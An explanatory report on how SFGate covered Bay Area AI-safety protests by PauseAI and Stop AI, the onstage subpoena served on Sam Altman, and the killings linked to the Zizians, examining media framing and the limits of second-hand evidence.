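# SFGate's reporting on AI safety protests and the Bay Area rationalist scene, 2023–2025

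## What is SFGate, and whom was it writing about?

SFGate is a free San Francisco news website that covers California news, culture, food, travel and technology. It belongs to Hearst, a US media company that also owns the city's main daily paper, the San Francisco Chronicle. Between 2023 and 2025, SFGate's reporters wrote about protests against companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and about killings that the press has linked to the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the Bay Area's rationalist community. Many of the people in both sets of stories believe advanced AI could end in catastrophe, but they have little else in common. This report draws on SFGate's coverage only second-hand, through other outlets that quoted or credited it.

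### A free site with its own newsroom

SFGate began during an eleven-day strike by San Francisco's newspaper workers in November 1994. The papers went online because readers could not get them in print. Vlae Kershner, SFGate's news director, recalled in CNN's *SFGate* (2016) that three San Francisco newspaper websites went up within 24 hours. People thought putting a newspaper online was a joke, and SFGate, called The Gate until 1998, had 105 visitors on its first day.

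Hearst has not owned the site continuously. *'The Gate' Re-alignment Joins Newspaper, TV Station on the Web*, a trade column by Outing from about 1996, described how the Chronicle's parent company bought out Hearst, which then owned the rival Examiner and a share of The Gate. The site had a staff of 16 and perhaps 30,000 to 40,000 visitors a day, and advertising already provided all its revenue. Hearst regained ownership in 2000, when it bought the Chronicle for $660 million, according to the journalism site Nieman Lab.

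In March 2013 the Chronicle opened a second site, SFChronicle.com, for "premium" stories and columns (Poynter, 2013), while SFGate stayed free. The paper dropped the paywall within five months. It kept the premium site but also put all its content on SFGate, so for some years an article on SFGate might well have come from the Chronicle.

SFGate and the Chronicle split into separate newsrooms in 2019, the year Grant Marek became SFGate's editor-in-chief, with a staff of 21. Marek told Kenningham that the newsrooms were "on different floors of the same building" in *How SFGATE is making local news pay and filling California’s news gaps*, a 2025 profile for a trade publication. All the coverage discussed here came after the split, so an SFGate story and a Chronicle story about the same protest come from two newsrooms under one owner.

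By the time of Kenningham's profile, SFGate had 60 employees, half of them working remotely. In April 2025 it had 27 million visits, which made it the 37th most popular news site in the United States and the most popular purely local one. Press Gazette, which had published Kenningham's profile, counted 18.5 million US visits in July 2026, down 29% from a year earlier. That implies about 26 million in July 2025, so traffic was close to the level Kenningham described when SFGate published its stories that spring and summer.

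A reader who comes back ten times counts as ten visits, so there are fewer readers than visits. In a July 2026 press release, SFGate, which styles its name SFGATE, claimed more than 8 million readers a month. Kenningham described the audience as current Californians, former Californians and tourists, and the newsroom has reporters in places like Lake Tahoe and Hawaii. None of these figures shows how many people read any single article about AI activists.

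Nearly all of SFGate's money came from advertising, most of it programmatic, meaning that software sells the space automatically. This may partly explain its headlines, since a site that earns money from each visit has a reason to make its stories sound as strange or alarming as it can. *Why SFGATE launched an app instead of a paywall*, a 2026 article from The Audiencers, describes a shift in the site's main measure of success from total visits to repeat visits, which suggests that total visits counted for more in the years before.

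But the same business also gives editors other reasons for their choices. Marek said he wanted a "New York Magazine for the West Coast", with longer features that would set SFGate apart from the more news-driven Chronicle. He also told Kenningham that coverage is worth more to advertisers when fewer outlets provide it, which is a reason to send a reporter to a small protest that other outlets have skipped. Advertising can make coverage softer as well as more sensational. Marek suggested that rival papers went easy on Disneyland because they had an advertising stake in it. Most of this comes from an editor describing his own site to the trade press, so it should be treated with some caution. A business model alone doesn't explain any headline. Tying a particular one to advertising would require evidence from inside the newsroom, such as an editor's account of why the desk chose those words.

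### The people in the stories

The rationalist community is the oldest of the groups and the hardest to define, since its members disagree about who belongs. It formed around a few blogs, above all LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members want to form true beliefs and act in ways that achieve their goals, and they draw on probability theory and psychologists' work on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong's users, a quarter had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The community is most active in the Bay Area, where many members live in shared houses.

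Two Berkeley nonprofits come up often in stories about the rationalist scene. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under a different name, first worked on designing a "friendly" AI. By 2023–24 it had concluded that human extinction was the default outcome of further AI development, and it turned to policy work and public argument. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of MIRI in 2012 and runs workshops on reasoning and bias. A person could attend CFAR's workshops or post on LessWrong for years without joining a protest.

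PauseAI, by contrast, is a campaign group. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, after putting his job as head of a software firm on hold. It wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems, an international agency similar to the one for atomic energy, and a rule that developers may train such systems only if they can guarantee safety. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, an article for Fortune, Goldman (2026) traced the group's name to an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, now PauseAI's largest single funder. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and lives in Berkeley, leads a separate organisation, PauseAI US, which demonstrates and lobbies Congress. It rejects both violence and peaceful lawbreaking.

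Stop AI grew out of a dispute over lawbreaking. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. They founded Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." PauseAI's explanation, quoted in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, is that its leadership "did not allow" the pair "to do illegal direct actions". PauseAI has an obvious interest in distancing itself from Stop AI, and Elmore spoke to Goldman only days after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But UnHerd's reporter, who interviewed Reichstadter, gives the same cause. It is unclear whether the two men left or Elmore threw them out, but that matters less than why they split.

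Stop AI, the newer group, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work, while PauseAI would in principle let training resume once developers had met a condition. Stop AI also practises civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and without violence to press a cause. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and a jury convicted one of them in June 2026 over a blockade in February 2025, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). Transformer describes Stop AI's attitude to the rest of the AI safety world as extremely adversarial.

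Even when the groups are clearly distinguished, it is easy to attribute an event to the wrong one. UnHerd reports that Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while Stop AI says it removed both founders that year. His hunger strike outside the AI company Anthropic came in September. If UnHerd's date is right, calling it a Stop AI hunger strike would be wrong, or at least imprecise. The person who served Altman with a subpoena on stage that November was from the public defender's office, not a protester.

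Unlike PauseAI and Stop AI, which aim their demands at AI companies and governments, the Zizians had grievances with rationalist leaders and organisations. Outsiders use the name for associates of Ziz LaSota, whose writings circulated among rationalists, but the associates do not use it themselves. They began on the edges of the Bay Area rationalist community, strongly emphasised veganism and anarchism, and then turned against the community's institutions. They accused rationalist organisations of discriminating against transgender people, using donors' money to pay off someone who had alleged sexual misconduct, and ignoring animals in their plans for a friendly AI. The press has linked the group to six deaths.

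The Zizians are related to the rationalists, and Stop AI is related to PauseAI. All four groups fear what advanced AI might do, but that is a weak reason to treat them as a single movement, since many people share the fear and only write about it.

Some observers think the main issue is the fear of AI itself. Goldman asked two of them about this in April 2026, after a 20-year-old allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's San Francisco home. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server and had asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argued that constant talk of extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath,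 author of a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

Weiss-Blatt and Lubrano disagree less than they seem to. Weiss-Blatt's claim is about what causes violence, which a single case cannot settle, while Lubrano's is about which groups belong in the same category. Even if apocalyptic rhetoric slightly raises the risk of violence, it would still be a mistake to describe a lawful lobbying group and a set of murder suspects as branches of one organisation.

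### Framing, and what second-hand evidence can tell

A reporter can get every fact right and still leave readers with that mistaken impression. This is usually called framing, the choice of words, facts and sources that suggests to readers what kind of story they are reading. Suppose six people sit down in front of a software company's doors until police take them away. One site runs the headline "Police arrest six at AI safety protest" and quotes a computer scientist on the risks. Another runs "Doomsday activists trap office workers" and quotes an employee who missed a train. Both reports could be accurate, but readers of the first would see a political dispute where readers of the second would see a nuisance.

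SFGate's framing is best judged from its complete articles, read in order. Quotations and credits in other outlets are a poorer substitute, but still useful. A quotation preserves wording, so it is solid evidence that SFGate printed a given phrase. A credit, typically a note that SFGate first reported something, is decent evidence that its reporters had a fact early or reached someone others had not.

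Neither gives the full text. A phrase that looks lurid on its own may have appeared with several paragraphs of patient explanation, or may have been quoted from a police officer. At many outlets an editor writes the headlines, so a careful story can have a harsh one.

Quotations and credits in other outlets also don't show how many articles SFGate published. Journalists credit a rival for an exclusive and quote its most striking lines, but they seldom cite its routine report of a small protest. The surviving sample therefore leans towards scoops and vivid language, and it probably makes the coverage look more dramatic than it was, though it's unclear by how much. If no other outlet mentions SFGate in connection with a protest, SFGate may have ignored the protest, or it may have published a report that nobody needed to cite. This evidence can support a claim that SFGate used a certain word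 for a certain group, but not a claim about the overall tone of its coverage, such as whether it usually treated the protesters as cranks or took them seriously.

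## How did SFGate cover protests at AI companies?

SFGate's most clearly credited protest coverage came in November 2025, after a man walked on stage in a San Francisco theatre with a subpoena for Sam Altman. SFGate identified the man, and at least three national outlets repeated its findings. Its coverage of other protests from 2023 to 2025 is harder to judge because, although many newsrooms described those protests, their reports contain little about what SFGate published.

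### PauseAI outside OpenAI

PauseAI began protesting in San Francisco almost as soon as it formed. Its list of past actions includes one at OpenAI on 20 May 2023 and another in the city on 29 September, labelled "not officially PauseAI". The best-documented protest took place on 12 February 2024, when dozens of people stood outside OpenAI's headquarters as employees left work, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. The month before, OpenAI had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and news soon followed that it had taken on the Pentagon as a client. The protesters wanted OpenAI to drop that client and stop working towards AGI.

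PauseAI organised the protest with No AGI, a group led by Sam Kirchner, who later co-founded Stop AI. The two groups already differed in much the same way as PauseAI and Stop AI later would. Kirchner thought nobody should ever build AGI and suggested emulating whole human brains instead. He talked to VentureBeat about people losing the meaning they get from work. A year later, at a Stop AI protest, he was talking about extinction, and told KQED, a Bay Area public broadcaster, that OpenAI was "literally building Skynet", the computer system that turns on humanity in the Terminator films.

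PauseAI's list of press coverage doesn't name SFGate, and neither does VentureBeat's article on the February protest outside OpenAI's office. But several entries on the list name no outlet, so SFGate may well have covered the protest. The headlines on the list differ in how they describe the protesters, who "gather" outside the office in VentureBeat's, "surround" it in one from NewsBytes, and "swarm" it in Futurism's.

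### The chained doors

Stop AI's best-known blockade took place on 22 February 2025. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group was going to lock OpenAI's doors and invited anyone who agreed to join in. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles, then he and others sat down in front of the doors.

According to evidence from a later trial, summarized in the San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), OpenAI then called 911 and asked for the protesters to be removed. Police told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the protest ended after they were cited and the chain was cut.

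FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, which drew on interviews by the Bay Area station KTVU, reported three arrests, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. Stop AI had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest. Some at the protest also called for further investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide. SFGate and the Chronicle have separate newsrooms, so the citation doesn't show whether or how SFGate covered the protest. Neither FOX 11 nor KQED cites SFGate on the blockade.

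KQED reported that OpenAI's offices were closed on 22 February, a Saturday, so the blockade can't have kept many people from their desks. Later reports tended to omit this. In *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, a short item for the local radio station KALW, Levy (2025) wrote that three members had "chained themselves" to OpenAI's doors the previous year to stop employees from going to work. Stop AI's blockades had begun in October 2024, so Levy may have had an earlier one in mind. In February 2025, though, the chain went through the door handles and not around anyone.

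The defendants readily admitted to KQED that they had prevented business operations at OpenAI, as the charges alleged, so the protest was more than a performance. They also said they were taking their misdemeanour charges to court to draw attention to their cause, which suggests that publicity mattered to them at least as much as disrupting the company's work.

### The hunger strikes

For his next protest, in September 2025, Reichstadter set up a folding chair and a sign outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and went on hunger strike. Accounts differ on whether the strike began on 31 August or 1 September. *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end*, in The San Francisco Standard, reports that he ate his last meal on the evening of 31 August and appeared outside the building the next day, which probably explains the discrepancy.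 During the strike he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes.

Reichstadter demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations. He also demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day of his hunger strike, Reichstadter gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. In 2022, he had gone 14 days without food to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

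Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a parallel strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same. He stopped on the advice of two doctors after he fainted, while Sheremet continued. The Standard wrote in its headline that the strikers were calling for "an end to AI", which is much broader than a halt that depends on what competitors do. One of its reporters visited Reichstadter on the street, and another listened as he coached Sheremet over a video call on how to manage without food.

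Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days without a response from Amodei. He said he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down", according to *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, a 2026 report by the local outlet Gazetteer SF. Neither the Standard nor Gazetteer SF mentions SFGate in connection with the strike.

Several local reports count the strike among Stop AI's actions, although UnHerd reported that Reichstadter had left the group in August. Gazetteer SF describes him as affiliated with Stop AI in 2026, and he stood beside its members at court in November 2025. He may have left and come back, or the group may be so loosely organized that leaving it doesn't mean much.

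### The subpoena

On Monday 3 November 2025, Altman spoke publicly with Steve Kerr, head coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team, at the Sydney Goldstein Theater. Near the start, a man climbed on stage and said he had a subpoena for Altman, a formal order to give evidence in a court case. The audience booed. The moderator, Manny Yekutiel, stopped the man, a security official took the papers, and the man left under escort.

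Anyone in the audience could reasonably have taken him for a prankster or a protester. KTVU's *Warriors coach Steve Kerr, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discuss leadership, innovation* described him in one short paragraph as a man from the audience who "briefly interrupted the program". It didn't identify him or mention any court case, and went straight on to Kerr's use of ChatGPT for a medical question. That was a fair enough account of what the audience saw, but it would have left readers thinking he was a heckler with a gimmick.

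The San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents criminal defendants who can't afford a lawyer, told SFGate that the man was one of its investigators. Its spokesperson, Valerie Ibarra, said he had "lawfully served" the subpoena because Altman was a potential witness in a pending criminal case. She added that investigators had already tried to deliver it at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal.

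The man on stage in the video was a city employee working for the lawyers of Stop AI members, who faced criminal charges over their blockades. He was delivering legal papers in that case to a witness whom the office had been unable to reach.

Outlets that picked up the office's confirmation to SFGate used it differently. In *Sam Altman Gets Served Subpoena Live Onstage*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Landymore centered the story on the reversal, first calling the man a "seeming intruder" and then writing "This was no prank", citing the confirmation. Landymore still wrote that Stop AI had "claimed responsibility" for the subpoena, a phrase usually used about bombings. Landymore also dated the event to Tuesday, while KTVU and the Daily Beast dated it to Monday.

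The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage* used "ambushed" in both its headline and its opening sentence. It didn't credit SFGate or mention the man's job, which changes the meaning of the story, until the fifth paragraph. The Daily Beast relied on SFGate for the man's identity but did some reporting of its own, including an interview with Kirchner, who said he hoped the blockades would give "some traction" to the idea that nobody should build something more intelligent than humans.

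About a week later, Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* treated the subpoena as a legal story from the first line. It explained what a public defender does and cited SFGate for the public defender's office's confirmation that the office had been trying to reach Altman for some time. It quoted Ibarra's statement, attributing it only to a spokesperson. It also wrote that Altman was "now required to appear" as a witness, which went further than Ibarra's statement.

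This soon turned out to be too strong. Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena, which would cancel the order to testify. On 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the judge who would preside over the trial, according to KQED. The court quashed the subpoena in December, Gazetteer SF later reported. That doesn't by itself mean the subpoena was delivered improperly, and the Daily Beast noted that in California a person can be served even after refusing to take the papers.

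All three articles rest on one statement to one newsroom, so they don't independently confirm it. The statement also came from an interested party, since Stop AI referred to "our public defender" when it celebrated the subpoena online. An employer is a very good source on whether a man works for it, but a less neutral one on whether he acted lawfully. Ibarra's statement, as the other outlets quote it, also doesn't explain why the investigator chose the stage over, say, the theatre's exit, so the delivery could have been a stunt even if it was legal.

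Still, SFGate made a considerable contribution through ordinary reporting. It obtained a public agency's answer, which KTVU's report on the event lacked. Three larger outlets relied on SFGate for that answer when they could have asked the agency themselves, though none of them quotes SFGate's headline.

Later coverage only partly reflected the correction. On 24 November, three weeks after SFGate had identified the investigator, a local radio station again presented serving the subpoena as something activists had done. Levy listed the subpoena among Stop AI's "direct actions against AI companies", next to its monthly protest and the hunger strike. In December, KQED wrote that a member of the group's "defense team" had served the subpoena, which is close to what the public defender's office had said.

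### The lockdown

Wired, a national technology magazine, was first to report the next major story about Stop AI. On 21 November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. An employee had written on the company's internal chat that someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, which relayed Wired's report. Wired didn't name the person. KQED later wrote that the authorities believed the threats came from Kirchner.

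Kirchner had posted just before four that morning that he was no longer part of Stop AI. The time comes from an Atlantic article quoted in *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*, an Effective Altruism Forum post. He was also due in court that day over the blockades, and when he didn't appear, Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest.

Stop AI published its own account the next day. It accused Kirchner of assaulting a fellow member, and wrote that the attack and his remarks made the group "fear that he might procure a weapon" and use it against employees of AI companies. It added that it still cared about him and, as Futurism reported, called itself "deeply committed to nonviolence".

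Stop AI would be expected to say so, but other evidence supports it. The prosecutors' account of the February blockade describes no violence. Stop AI also published its reasons for fearing one of its founders, which a group trying to protect its reputation at any cost would be unlikely to do. Neither point shows what Kirchner intended. When the first of the blockade trials opened in 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he disappeared. At a press conference, the defendant, Wynd Kaufmyn, turned to the livestream camera and asked him to get in touch.

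The subpoena and the lockdown make Stop AI hard to describe. In the first case, a man looked like a threat until his employer explained what he was doing. In the second, a founder of the openly nonviolent group alarmed even his own colleagues. Levy's report on the 21 November hearing, published three days later, quoted Stop AI's interim leader calling it "a nonviolent activist group." That was a reasonable account of the group's principles, but the report didn't mention the lockdown or Kirchner's absence, the biggest news about the group that week.

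KQED and Futurism credit the lockdown story to Wired, and neither cites SFGate on it. This may be because Wired had a message from inside OpenAI. SFGate's scoop on the subpoena had required only a city agency spokesperson willing to talk.

### The conviction of Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, was one of three defendants in the blockade case, with Reichstadter and Kirchner. She went to trial alone. Kirchner was missing, and Reichstadter had returned to OpenAI's headquarters on 4 December 2025, apparently violating a judge's order, and spent at least that night in San Francisco County Jail. Gazetteer SF described Kaufmyn as the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in the city.

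Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. To succeed, a defendant in a case like this would have to persuade a jury that the danger from AI was serious enough to justify locking a door. About 20 supporters held a press conference at City Hall before the hearing, and Gazetteer SF reported that it was the only news outlet to attend. The report is rare direct evidence that SFGate did not attend an event, although it covers only one morning. Kaufmyn partly blamed the low press turnout on short notice, as the court had told her only the previous Thursday when to appear.

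The defence called Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, as an expert witness, but the jury convicted Kaufmyn. The district attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. The four misdemeanour counts were interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) repeated the list, including the word "riot". That is the offence's legal name, but it suggests something very unlike the scene in the San Francisco District Attorney's Office's own summary of the evidence, in which the protesters sit in front of a padlocked door and decline to move to the sidewalk.

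Kaufmyn received a 14-day sentence, of which she expected to serve seven, and was ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan told reporters that the judge, Michael Begert, had dismissed the business-interference count "because of first amendment issues". If so, three of the four convictions remained. That August, Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* carried a recording of Kaufmyn speaking from jail and still listed business interference among the charges behind her sentence. Like Al Bawaba, it described her as the first person jailed for protesting against AI, qualifying this with "believed to be". Reichstadter had been in the same county jail eight months earlier without a conviction. Kaufmyn's case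 differed because she was jailed as punishment after a trial.

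## How did SFGate cover the Zizian killings?

SFGate was a few days behind other newsrooms on the killings linked to the Zizians, which became national news in January 2025, whereas other outlets had relied on its reporting for the subpoena story. The best-documented part of its coverage of the killings is its use of the label "death cult". Whether that label was fair depends partly on what prosecutors can prove, and no jury has yet ruled on any of the six deaths.

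### The six deaths and the charges

The first death happened in Vallejo. Curtis Lind, who had kept a boat in the same harbour as several of LaSota's associates, let them live in trailers and box trucks on a lot he owned there. They allegedly stopped paying rent during the pandemic, and Lind sued. According to court records cited in Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025), a tenant named Suri Dao asked Lind for help with a water leak on the morning of 13 November 2022, though other accounts give the 15th. Prosecutors allege that Dao and Emma Borhanian stabbed him repeatedly and that Alexander Leatham drove a sword through his chest. Lind, who was 80, shot Borhanian dead with a pistol and wounded Leatham. He survived but was left blind in one eye.

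Prosecutors charged Dao and Leatham with attempting to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian. They argue that the two were responsible for Borhanian's death even though Lind shot her (Courthouse News, 2025). Courthouse News reported that Leatham told the court, "I am an innocent woman!" In December 2025 the judge suspended Dao's case over doubts about Dao's fitness to stand trial (Courthouse News, *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns*, 2025). The trial is now due to start in January 2027.

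Richard and Rita Zajko died of gunshot wounds at their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, on 31 December 2022. Their daughter Michelle had got to know LaSota that year. The authorities long called her only a person of interest and did not charge her with murder until June 2026. ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026) shows that the case against her is circumstantial. A neighbour's camera recorded two people leaving a car and a voice saying "Mom". Investigators linked ballistics evidence from the house to shell casings in Zajko's backyard in Vermont, and found a list on her phone of things that had gone wrong in the killing. The district attorney, Tanner Rouse, admitted "We don't have a smoking gun" and doesn't know who was with her. Zajko denies the killings and has suggested in court filings that her father may have shot her mother and himself, according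 to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Member of cultlike Zizians group charged in the killings of her parents* (2026), an Associated Press report.

On 17 January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death outside his property. Lind was the only eyewitness against Dao and Leatham, and prosecutors say the killer wanted to stop him from testifying. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist. Lacy reported Snyder's not-guilty plea in *A Zizian follower pleads not guilty to murdering Vallejo landlord*, a newsletter item that credits the Chronicle.

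Three days after Lind's death, Border Patrol agents in Coventry, Vermont, stopped a car carrying Teresa Youngblut and Ophelia Bauckholt. Prosecutors say Youngblut drew a handgun and fired at one of the agents, David Maland, who died of a single wound to the neck. Another agent wounded Youngblut and killed Bauckholt, who was allegedly reaching for a gun. Youngblut at first faced assault and firearms charges. Prosecutors added a murder charge later in 2025 and are seeking the death penalty. She has pleaded not guilty. According to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026), her lawyer told the court in July 2026 that the stop had lasted 36 minutes and that the defence had received little of the evidence after 18 months. He asked for an order to preserve the contents of the officers' phones. That September, the case had its first hearing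 in over a year.

Maryland police arrested LaSota, Zajko and a third associate, Daniel Blank, on 16 February 2025. All three pleaded not guilty to trespassing, gun and drug charges. LaSota also denies a federal charge of possessing guns while a fugitive. A judge ordered a competency evaluation for her in March 2026, and in November she was preparing to represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). None of these charges is for a killing. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* counted cases in three states, and Pennsylvania has since become the fourth.

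### Who connected the cases

Until late January 2025, the killings looked like separate local crimes. On January 27, the Chronicle reported that Lind's killing might be tied to deaths elsewhere in the country, and the Times Union of Albany, another Hearst paper, ran a similar story that day. By January 28, Open Vallejo, a small newsroom in Lind's city, had reported that a marriage licence connected Snyder and Youngblut, the suspects in killings at opposite ends of the country.

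Open Vallejo also pointed to LessWrong posts alleging that the three people in the 2022 attack on Lind were associates of LaSota. Rationalists had been warning one another about LaSota's circle for years, so some of what reporters told the public in January came from the community the group had left. Drawing on that community made the reporting faster and led reporters to adopt some of its vocabulary.

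SFGate published a story on 30 January, but none of the other coverage discussed here quotes it, so nothing useful is known about it except its date. The next day the Chronicle ran a long profile of LaSota, along with maps and a timeline of the deaths. SFGate's long article, by Andrew Chamings and Katie Dowd, appeared on 13 February. By then the main connections had been in print for two weeks, and the passages quoted elsewhere read like a summary of them for readers new to the story. Such a summary was useful because the case was confusing and SFGate is free, while the Chronicle charges for much of its work.

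The article described LaSota as missing and wanted. Police found her three days later, after the owner of the land in Maryland where she was trying to camp recognised her from news coverage and called them. There is no evidence that the owner saw that coverage in SFGate or any other particular outlet.

### The February article

SFGate's headline was "A 'death cult' on the run: The Bay Area fringe group terrorizing America". Quotation marks like those around "death cult" usually mean the phrase is borrowed. Reason, a libertarian magazine, had already used it in a 31 January headline about "California's Rationalist-Linked Death Cult", but it's unclear whether SFGate took the phrase from there.

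SFGate used "Terrorizing America" without quotation marks, so it was making that claim itself, and the claim is harder to defend. Lind was the former landlord of two of the defendants, the Zajkos were the parents of another, and Maland died during a traffic stop. These are terrible crimes if the prosecutors are right, but they don't amount to a campaign against the public.

SFGate's text was more careful than the headline, though not consistently, judging by Raw Story's *Bay Area 'death cult' with Google tie linked to 'sprawling web'*, which quotes it at some length. SFGate referred to "a sprawling web of violence across America" that had left at least six people dead. The number was right, but two of the six were members of the group, one shot by Lind and the other by a federal agent. A reader who saw the figure next to the words "death cult" would probably assume that the cult had killed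 all six.

SFGate also wrote that four people "who are allegedly Zizian cult members" were in custody on homicide charges. "Allegedly" qualifies only their membership, so the sentence presents the cult's existence as fact. The count also seems to be one too high. In February 2025, Dao, Leatham and Snyder faced murder charges, while Youngblut, the other suspect then in jail over the killings, faced only the assault and firearms charges. SFGate's article appears to have got this right further down, since Raw Story credits it with reporting that Youngblut was charged with assault.

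In another quoted passage, SFGate reported that the FBI declined to comment for the story but had "pointed toward the wider conspiracy" in an earlier statement. Chamings and Dowd did ask the FBI for comment, then, but they also wrote about a conspiracy as an established fact. Nearly two years later, no reported charge alleges that the killings were part of a single plot. Zajko faces a conspiracy charge in Pennsylvania, but it concerns only her parents' deaths.

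SFGate was more careful than some of its competitors to avoid presuming a defendant's guilt. Courthouse News wrote that Lind "was killed in January 2025 by another Zizian, Maximilian Snyder", and added in the same sentence that Snyder was awaiting trial. In the passages quoted by Raw Story, SFGate never states that a named person committed a killing.

The article's reference to Google and NASA became more prominent when Raw Story repeated it. Raw Story paraphrased SFGate as noting that some members had worked for one or the other "before the arrests began". At least one of these jobs was only an internship, LaSota's at NASA. SFGate's headline mentions neither employer, but Raw Story's mentions a "Google tie", leaves out NASA, and appears above a stock photograph of Google. Readers who saw only that headline might well have thought that Google had something to do with the violence.

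Raw Story also notes that the article included in-depth descriptions of the alleged members, which could have given readers a much fuller picture than the headline did. But Raw Story repeats almost nothing from those descriptions and instead covers the parts most likely to attract readers.

### "Cult", "cultlike" and other labels

Most large outlets settled on a weaker term than "death cult". The Associated Press, whose reports run in hundreds of newspapers, used "cultlike" when police arrested LaSota and was still using it when prosecutors charged Zajko in 2026. The Chronicle used "mysterious group" and "fringe group" in its January headlines and had switched to "cult-like" by 8 February. The New York Times also used "fringe group", and the Philadelphia Inquirer used "extremist group". Police in Maryland were blunter, describing the people they found in box trucks as having "ties with the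 Zizians Cult".

Some outlets covered the case with little use of the word "cult." ABC News reported the charges against Zajko under a headline about a woman and her parents, and "cultlike" appeared only in captions to an Associated Press picture. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into zizian ideology and violence* (2025) used "cult-like" but focused on Leatham, a promising mathematics student whose life deteriorated after an arrest at a protest. That article gives readers a sense of Leatham as a person, which a headline about a fringe group on the run is less likely to do.

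Courthouse News called the Zizians an "anti-AI group", which is probably the most misleading of these labels. The Zizians feared AI, but none of the alleged victims was involved in building it. The phrase fits PauseAI or Stop AI much better, and a Bay Area reader could easily have confused the Zizians with those groups.

LaSota's lawyers said in court filings that she avoids the term "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, ABC7 Los Angeles reported. She has an obvious reason to say so, because jurors who believe she led a cult may more easily believe she ordered its crimes. But part of her objection has some force. The associates never claimed to have a leader or members, and an anonymous critic in the rationalist community coined "Zizians" in a post that also called them a cult. Newspapers adopted the name and often repeated the accusation.

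Other evidence makes "cultlike" a reasonable word for a news report. LaSota's writings set out a whole moral system, with its own theory of the mind. Members of the group also claimed to practise a form of sleep deprivation meant to "jailbreak" the mind and make them more committed to their cause. Bauckholt and Youngblut each cut off their friends before they travelled to Vermont. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the workshop nonprofit CFAR who had known LaSota, compared the group's beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. "Death cult" goes further, because it suggests that killing was the group's purpose. Where prosecutors have offered motives, they have been more ordinary. They say that Lind was killed because he was a witness. Rouse said he couldn't work out what had led Zajko to kill her parents.

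### The 2019 protest and the break with the rationalists

The term "fringe group" doesn't specify what the Zizians were on the fringe of, and people who knew the rationalist scene argued about this far more than about the word "cult". LaSota had moved to the Bay Area to join the rationalists and the effective altruists, a related movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of a CFAR programme because of her strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more staff raised concerns.

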